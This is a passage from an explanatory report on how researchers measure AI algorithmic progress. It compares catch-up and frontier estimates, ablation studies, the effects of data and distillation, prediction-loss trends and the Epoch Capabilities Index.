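Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability any model has reached. A single release can contribute to both. For example, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

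Followers can be expected to catch up quickly because they know the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the leader's larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of a language model called BERT for about 3% of the training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute that went into BERT, which had to exist before anyone could distill it. Distillation therefore saved compute for followers but couldn't have helped anyone reach BERT's level first.

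Catch-up progress matters most for the spread of dangerous abilities, and so for the compute thresholds discussed earlier. In the extreme case that *The Closing Window* considers, one consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Forecasting when AI will first be able to automate research requires an estimate of frontier progress. Epoch AI's 2024 figure averages over all the models in the dataset, whether or not they led the field or used compute efficiently, so it is not a clean estimate of either kind of progress. It also covers only pretraining.

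### The 60-fold estimate

MIRI's December 2025 estimate is explicitly about catch-up. It combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), MIRI picks out the models that reached at least that level with less compute than any earlier model that did so. It plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

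| Index level | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold | 0 |

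The weights are subjective and favour levels with more data. The weighted average of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. The unweighted median is 16-fold.

The average depends heavily on the line for 45 points. Without it, the same weights would give an average of about 25-fold. That line starts in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. MIRI acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week, but it found that the line stays very steep even without Grok 3.

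MIRI also checked the trend against two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The later model came out about seven and a half months after the earlier one, did better on benchmarks, and needed roughly 7.8 × 10²³ operations to train instead of 8.6 × 10²⁴. That is an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to about 47-fold a year. However, the later model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, so part of the reduction in training compute was offset by the extra compute needed to run the model.

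In the online discussion of the estimate, one commenter objected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the result. MIRI dropped both and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer:

- **Instability.** The lines vary enormously, and choices that shouldn't matter much change them a lot. When MIRI included models with less certain compute figures, one line implied a yearly saving of 26 quadrillion-fold.
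- **Test preparation.** Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, or trained them on text that contained the answers.
- **Cost of use.** Training compute is a worse guide to total cost once models can reason at length, as the Qwen comparison shows.
- **Missing models.** OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but MIRI had no good compute figure for it. Including it could have made that line less steep.

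The same commenter agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up. MIRI forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year. The commenter forecast about 13-fold, but thought this test would overstate true catch-up. MIRI's overall best guess is also 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. That is a third of the 60-fold figure in the title, which comes from one way of averaging.

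### Estimates from a combined capability scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a more statistical approach to recent models. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To estimate efficiency, they assumed that

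capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. They then calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77 log points a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

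If the formula is right, better algorithms and data would have raised the best capability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute had stayed the same, a little over half of the total yearly gain. The remaining 0.25 units would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold each year, close to the 5-fold yearly growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest training runs.

The 6-fold figure is very uncertain, ranging from 1-fold to 50-fold, and most of the uncertainty comes from k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. When k is low, extra compute explains less of the improvement in leading models, so the formula attributes more of it to algorithms.

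Other choices also change the estimate, even with the same collection of models and benchmarks. Following the models with the best b at each date, rather than the most capable ones, raises it to 9-fold. Estimating k from every model with known compute lowers it to about 3-fold, and a standard regression on compute and release date raises it to 20-fold.

Ho and colleagues also made a direct check similar to MIRI's method. For each narrow band of capability, they found the first model in it and then each later model that had used less compute than any before it. Where at least three models qualified, they fitted a line. Across ten overlapping bands, estimated yearly savings in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

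They consider this check less reliable than the formula. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply a saving of about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year. MIRI replies that the direct method at least uses more models than the 12 behind k. Both criticisms are fair, since each of MIRI's lines is based on two to eight models.

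The direct medians of 10-fold and 16-fold and the formula's 6-fold and 9-fold suggest that the recent rate for general capability is above 3-fold a year, but they don't narrow it down much further. Ho's best guess, which tries to include post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The difference from the 2024 estimate doesn't show an acceleration, because the target changed from predicting text to passing benchmarks. *The Closing Window* gives a single range of 3-fold to 60-fold, which combines an average for pretraining since 2012 with a catch-up rate for whole models since 2023.

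### What a fixed target leaves out

With a fixed target, the result is a ratio between two amounts of compute, so an analyst only has to know which models reached the target, not how much better one model is than another. If Artificial Analysis squared every score on its index, the same models would pass the level that is now 45 points, and MIRI's line for that level would not change. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lacks this advantage because it relies on capability rising linearly with the logarithm of compute on one particular scale.

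The ratio is well defined only once the analyst has chosen the test, the performance level and which compute to count. For example, counting the teacher model's training run could erase a large reduction in compute from distillation. Leaving that run out is sensible when forecasting how soon followers will catch up, if the teacher would have existed anyway.

A more basic limit is that the older method must be able to reach the target performance. Suppose an old design can read only the last 1,000 tokens of a document, and answering a test question requires a detail 50,000 tokens back. More compute would improve the old model in many ways, but the model still couldn't read that detail. A new design that reads the whole document therefore has no finite compute-equivalent gain on this test. On a test with short documents, the same design might have a gain of 1.2.

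Whether post-training gains can be measured as efficiency is unsettled. The first version of Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, had a category for algorithmic changes that can't really be measured this way. A commenter argues that most of post-training doesn't belong in that category, because a small model with post-training can match a larger one without it. But the commenter also says that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gave models abilities in advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

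Both points can be right, because they apply to different targets. On an easy test, the older recipe succeeds with enough compute, so there is a ratio between the compute it needs and the compute the newer one needs. On a hard test, the older recipe may fail at any affordable scale, or at any scale at all. An August 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

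An analyst can try to estimate the missing figure by extending the older method's trend until it reaches the new level of performance. The estimate then depends on models that nobody has trained. If the trend implies 10⁴⁰ operations, far more than anyone could perform, nobody can test whether the older method would have worked at that scale or levelled off long before.

Catch-up progress also doesn't measure the first step of the two-step pattern that OpenAI described, in which a new ability appears before anyone can match it with less computing power. A catch-up trend can therefore help a government estimate when smaller laboratories will match today's best model, but not when a model will first gain an ability that none yet has.

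## How much of the efficiency gain comes from new ideas

Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that efficiency gains come from a stream of inventions that each make training slightly more efficient. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet both models are transformers, and the differences in their design look far too small to explain a gain that large.

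Ho suggests two other causes: better data, and a few old ideas that become more valuable as developers use more compute. Neither requires innovation in the narrow sense of a steady supply of new ideas.

### Small gains from small changes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct Epoch AI's total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold from the contributions of individual changes. In ablation experiments, they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

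Most of the components had little effect on efficiency. A newer activation function (the rule that sets each node's output) improved it 1.17-fold, a newer way of marking word order 1.44-fold, and a change in where the network normalizes its signals 1.87-fold. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%. Together, the changes tested in the ablations account for less than a 10-fold gain. The researchers estimate from other published work that innovations they didn't test multiply this by less than another 10-fold, for a total gain under 100-fold.

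Multiplying the separate gains also gives too high a total. When the researchers reverted four components together, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.43 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. They also found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it against alternatives. For both reasons, a forecaster who multiplied the gains reported in papers would overestimate progress.

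### An old idea that gains value with scale

The researchers then trained modern transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) at a range of sizes. The LSTM is a recurrent design that was common in language models before the transformer. It needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4, which takes more compute with either design.

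The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, an improvement whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used. The revised version of the paper gives a fitted curve for each design:

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The LSTM has the smaller constant, which helps it at very small scale, but the transformer's loss falls faster as compute (C) grows. The curves cross at about 10¹³ operations. To find the gain at any larger scale, take the transformer's loss and work out how much compute the LSTM formula needs to match it:

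| Transformer's compute | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7.2 | 10¹³ | 1-fold |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.4 | 2 × 10²¹ | 220-fold |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300-fold |

On these curves, the transformer's efficiency gain grows from 2-fold at about 5 × 10¹³ operations to 100-fold at a little over 10¹⁸, without any improvement to the transformer itself. But the researchers fitted the curves to runs of roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations, so the rows outside that range are extrapolations.

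The second scale-dependent change they found was Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and data. By their formula, a developer who had followed the 2020 advice exactly would gain about 1.1-fold in efficiency from the correction at 10¹⁸ operations and about 7-fold at 10²³. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake may have lasted until 2022 because it wasted little compute while developers' runs were small, and because finding it required a batch of expensive runs.

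In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, all the gains multiply to 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 2,700. The paper describes this as 89% of the total, which is its share on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 22,000-fold is about three times the paper's total, and better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements might explain the difference. The gap would be a little larger over equal periods, because Epoch AI's estimate covers nine years instead of eleven.

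The revised version lowers the total to 3,360-fold, but this figure is very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Making the gap 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations, gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho makes a similar criticism of the first version, which used small experiments to draw conclusions about runs 100,000 times as large. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the transformer's advantage. The paper gives good evidence that this advantage grew across the scales tested, but much weaker evidence for any particular total.

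Other work suggests that changes besides these two also produce scale-dependent gains. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The research organization Forethought disputes this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, where Tillman cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, with the gain still rising in both. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Starting a large run from a smaller model's trained weights saves more as compute grows, up to 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ operations.

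### The choice of reference model

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts design every year and changed only the amount of compute, the design's advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at 2-fold, if their constant figure is right, so measured progress would be zero. Both results are correct for the same models, but the first would be a poor guide for a developer who already uses transformers and wants to know how much next year's methods will save.

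Byrnes describes the first result as continued gains from a one-time switch from the LSTM to the transformer. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew 10-fold between 2018 and 2025 because models became larger, Epoch AI's method would record an extra 10-fold algorithmic improvement, or nearly 40% a year, even though the algorithm stayed the same.

The performance target matters for a related reason, since a harder target usually requires more compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at a target of 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. The second rate implies a roughly 250,000-fold saving each year, so at least part of the difference must be an artefact of the method. Still, the measured rate can depend on the target, even within one dataset.

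### When compute and the calendar rise together

Suppose the gain from an old idea grows with the square root of compute, and leading developers quadruple their compute every year. The gain then doubles each year without any new ideas. An analyst who fits a yearly trend to the leading models will report that algorithms became twice as efficient each year.

Suppose instead that researchers discover a 2-fold saving every year, and that each saving works equally well at any scale. The leading models would improve in the same way, so no statistical method could distinguish the two cases using data from those models alone. When two possible causes rise together, a problem called collinearity, we can't tell from the data which of them produced the effect. The problem is serious in practice because the compute used by leading models has grown steadily, at about 4.2-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues'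 data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has the same problem with a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete, which has risen at nearly the same rate as compute.

Comparing large and small models from the same year would help distinguish the cases, because only in the first case would we expect a bigger gain for the large ones. Epoch AI tried some formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time, but its preferred formula keeps that benefit fixed. Ho and colleagues couldn't test whether the gain depends on scale in their study of recent models because they lacked comparable models across a wide enough range of compute.

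Such comparisons also have a weakness, explained in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025). The quality of developers' methods affects how much compute and data they choose to use. A company with excellent methods might release the leading model after training on a modest amount of data, while a rival with worse methods uses far more data to keep up. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods will conclude that extra data helps very little.

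That mistake inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress. To convert a yearly fall in loss into a saving, the analyst estimates how much extra data would have produced the same fall. If data seems to help very little, that amount will be very large. Controlled experiments give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on loss, while Epoch AI's fit gives about 0.04. Whitfill's rough ninefold correction comes from the ratio of these exponents. It divides the logarithm of the saving by nine, which would reduce a yearly saving of 2.8-fold to about 1.12-fold.

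Epoch AI attributes its low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset, and Whitfill agrees that the two results could differ for many reasons. The bias would reverse if the companies with the best methods also used the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a moderate correlation between methods and data produced estimates from 16.5% to 93% a year when the true rate was 45%. The best remedy is an experiment in which researchers assign the methods and compute themselves, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but such experiments have so far been tiny by the standards of leading developers.

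### Data and learning from stronger models

Byrnes divides algorithmic progress in language models into five categories. Most of them contain new ideas, but some of the gains in them have other causes:

| Category | Examples | Is it a new idea? |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The transformer, better optimizers | Yes, when developers first adopt it, but not each time they scale it up |
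| Long context | Methods that let a model handle long documents | Yes, though tests on short texts miss most of the benefit |
| Optimization for particular hardware | Faster attention software, less precise arithmetic | Often, though some of the work only keeps larger systems running as well as before |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | A new technique is; buying more examples is not |
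| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Training on human feedback, long reasoning, images | Yes, but a compute saving may not exist |

Gains from hardware optimization are easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed during training. The company buys more chips, and because the larger number is harder to coordinate, the figure drops to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers may have had clever ideas, but their work only gave the company the full benefit of its new chips. An analyst who has already counted the extra compute shouldn't also count a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms.

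As a check, Byrnes looks at Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The cost of training a model to that level fell roughly 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. Byrnes suggests this might be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimization and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but if they are roughly right, learning algorithms plausibly account for only about a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

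In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that forecasts should treat data as a separate factor from compute and algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Beren attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Llama 2 might do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover them. Beren relies more on experience than on detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that tests old and new training methods, each with old and new data.

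Patel and Han later ran an experiment of this kind. They combined model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, which isn't comparable when the training text differs. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, or 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year. Using the latest of both reduced it about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

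This supports Beren's view for small models on these benchmarks, but the result may not carry over to large ones. A small model can store little, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model can store more, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training text. Tillman cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but did harm with enough compute. Patel and Han think the main value of model research may have been making huge training runs possible, which an experiment with small runs can't measure.

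The choice of benchmark also matters. One dataset in the experiment, the Pile, draws on many kinds of text, including scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on an older set of web pages, but the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test might well have reversed the order.

Whether better data counts as innovation depends on how the developer got it. Training a classifier to find useful text was a new method when someone first did it. Paying twice as many experts to write examples is an increase in inputs, much like buying more chips. Both the classifier and the extra examples would appear as algorithmic progress in an estimate that subtracts only the contribution of compute.

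Distillation was once a new idea, but most of its benefit now depends on the quality of the teacher model. Whenever a company builds a stronger large model, it can use the same technique to improve its small ones. Byrnes thinks this explains most of the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. Ho doubts that data and distillation can explain all the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. But Ho thinks better data explains more of the recent gains than scale does, since capabilities rose in a year when training compute grew little.

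### Progress with data and size held fixed

Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the contribution of new methods more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants can't change the data and can barely change the model's size, so neither can explain the improvement, which Gundlach puts at about 1.6-fold a year.

Because the contest measures time, Gundlach had AI tools estimate how many operations each record run used. Almost the whole speedup came from doing fewer operations, and everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, added only about 1.1-fold. The contest began in 2024 with software that was already well optimized, so those other savings may have been larger in earlier years.

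The yearly rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. Contestants achieved the roughly 30-fold gain in less than two years, a rate of more than 6-fold a year. Gundlach instead spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release, treating the contest as a stand-in for progress on models of that type. That seems reasonable for records set with methods that other researchers had developed since 2019, but less so for those set with tricks that suit only the contest.

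Gundlach compares the result with the earlier experiments, which imply a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. The two estimates agree less closely than they seem to, because the 155-fold gain includes the switch to the transformer, while every speedrun entry started from a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun gives 6.77-fold. Gundlach acknowledges the mismatch and suspects that some speedrun tricks don't work in larger models and that the earlier experiments missed some innovations.

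The 1.6-fold rate is therefore a rough estimate for small models, and it leaves out any innovation that helps only at large scale. Adding improvements in data would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, but that figure relies on incomplete information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. Gundlach thinks much of the extra gain came from using data better, for instance by not repeating the same text many times. Better text alone might account for a 2-fold to 4-fold gain over the period.

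### When the cause matters

Someone predicting next year's best model may not need to know what caused the efficiency gains. If compute, data and research all keep growing as they have, a trend fitted to past models should still work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for example, uses one number for combined progress in algorithms and data, and finds that allowing for scale dependence would not change its results.

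The cause of the efficiency gain matters when one of those inputs is about to change, for example if growth in compute slows. It also matters to a government that wants to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, which is one reason it would also restrict research. If much of that fall happened only because runs grew, a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

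Forethought estimates that the efficiency of pretraining doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The 13-month figure spreads the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025. Spreading it over Gundlach's longer period gives 18 months. After five years, these three rates would cut the compute needed to match a given model by about 380-fold, 25-fold and 10-fold. Even the slowest rate depends mostly on the transformer, so progress under a cap on compute could be even slower unless someone made another discovery of that size.

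But progress under a compute cap could also be faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that developers may have found so many ideas that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. They had little reason to look for ideas that would help only if compute stayed fixed. A cap would give them a reason to look, and we can't tell from the historical record what they would find.

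The opposite policy, letting compute grow while restricting research, looks harder to enforce. Good ideas whose advantage grows with scale are easier to notice in larger runs. Forethought gives the example of a world that never discovered the transformer. Even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers there could hardly miss it.

The cause of an efficiency gain also affects who benefits. Scale-dependent ideas mainly help companies that can afford large runs, while a laboratory limited to 10¹⁸ operations gets much less from them. Distillation helps smaller developers most, but only while they have access to a stronger model's outputs. A forecast of how quickly they will catch up should therefore consider that leading companies may cut off that access.

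## Innovation as capability: prediction loss, benchmark indexes and time horizons

Innovation can also mean only frontier progress, which is any improvement in what the best models can do, whatever the cause. Under this definition, a developer that quadruples its compute and repeats last year's methods has innovated if its new model beats every earlier one. Matching the leading model at a tenth of the cost does not count as innovation.

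It is hard to find a score that works for both a model from 2020 and one from 2026. Researchers mostly measure how well a model predicts text, how it performs across many benchmarks, or how long a task it can complete.

### Prediction loss

OpenAI reports its figures as log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2.

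The company tests every model on the same sample of its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Each loss corresponds to a typical probability for the correct token (strictly, a geometric mean):

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
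| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The rise from 37% to 47% looks small compared with the change in what the models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A forecaster could therefore predict the loss of next year's model correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do.

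Loss has the advantage that developers have relied on it for years without running out of room to lower it. But OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss on its code could go. The choice of text also limits how far back a series can go. OpenAI's series starts at GPT-3.5 because the text used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3 makes code a poor test of their general ability.

Comparisons between companies are harder because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.95. The first model's total loss is 200 and the second's is 190, so the second predicts the file better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing total loss by the number of bytes makes the results comparable, and Microsoft has suggested reporting them that way. Zvi reports that Microsoft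 could already compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had permission to use the test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's data cover 13 base models (models before post-training). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight segments, with a change of slope in February 2026. They left one internal OpenAI model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first segment and 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as steep. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one year at the second.

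The scaling laws that Weng (2026) reviews in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* would lead us to expect the opposite. If the removable part of the loss starts at 1.00, compute grows 5-fold each year, and the exponent is the 0.093 from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, then the removable part shrinks by 14% each year. The loss therefore falls by 0.14 in the first year, 0.12 in the second and 0.10 in the third. Steady growth in effective compute would also make the loss fall by less each year.

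If the law stayed the same, effective compute would have to grow more than seven times as fast in log points for the loss to fall seven times as fast. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would have to grow more than 128-fold a year. It is hard to believe that such growth could last, but it could happen briefly if a company had a backlog of improvements to apply.

OpenAI's own explanation is mostly of this kind. It credits long-term investments in research and compute more than automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. gw (2026) makes the case in more detail in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot, as two years of research coming to fruition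 together. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it had not been able to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks other explanations have to beat it.

The earlier data fit this account. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely moved for most of three years, apart from GPT-4.5. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the 2026 model at 0.76, it fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, only about twice METR's rate for the earlier period. If OpenAI has used up its backlog, this average is probably a better guide to the next few years than the recent slope. If AI is now speeding up pretraining research, the recent slope could continue or steepen. About nine months of data from one company isn't enough to tell which is happening.

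There are also doubts about the measurements. Zvi relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. That change came too early to cause a bend in 2026. But if the new tokens were longer, they would have raised the loss per token and hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the earlier slope too shallow and the sevenfold ratio too high. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

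### Saturation and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Outsiders can learn little from a model's loss on a private codebase about whether it can answer a chemistry question or repair a program. Benchmarks test such abilities directly, but they eventually saturate, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. Researchers then write a harder one, whose scores don't continue the old series. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that benchmarks hard enough to test the models of a few years from now don't exist yet, so nobody can forecast scores on them.

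A test can also fail to distinguish between models at the bottom of its range. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 and its predecessor, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the top, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The useful range is often narrower than 0% to 100%, because guessing earns 25% on a test with four options and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

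The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where:

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals D_b scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high when the questions are all about equally hard.
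- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

Only the scores are known at the start. Suppose models A and B take two tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | 88% | 73% |

The first step is to reverse σ by taking the natural logarithm of score/(1 − score). This turns 27%, 73% and 88% into about −1, 1 and 2.

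The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to fix both. Setting the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 gives capabilities of 1 for A and 2 for B. The hard test then gives two equations:

α × (1 − D) = −1

α × (2 − D) = 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives α = 2, and so D = 1.5.

Suppose model C takes only the hard test and scores 88%. Then 2 × (C − 1.5) = 2, so its capability is 2.5, and the formula predicts 92% on the easy test. Moving from B to C adds 15 points on the hard test but only about 4 on the easy one, because the easy test is close to saturation. The gain on the index is 0.5 whichever test is used. The index can compare A with C even if A never took the hard test, provided enough other models took both tests.

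The example has an exact solution because it has four scores and four unknowns. The real calculation has far more scores than unknowns, and no set of values matches every score. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks, and dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They searched numerically for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

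On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public ECI applies the same method to newer data and reports scores as larger numbers. On that index, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, both from September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the newer scores are about as uncertain, GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 means little, but its 12-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro in under a year is probably real.

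Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so a model at 166 can't be called about 8% more capable than one at 154. A gain of five points also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies have different priorities. The formula also tends to overestimate how hard the newest benchmarks are when almost every model scores near zero on them.

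### How METR measures a time horizon

The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform on it. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it, which has the advantage of a familiar unit.

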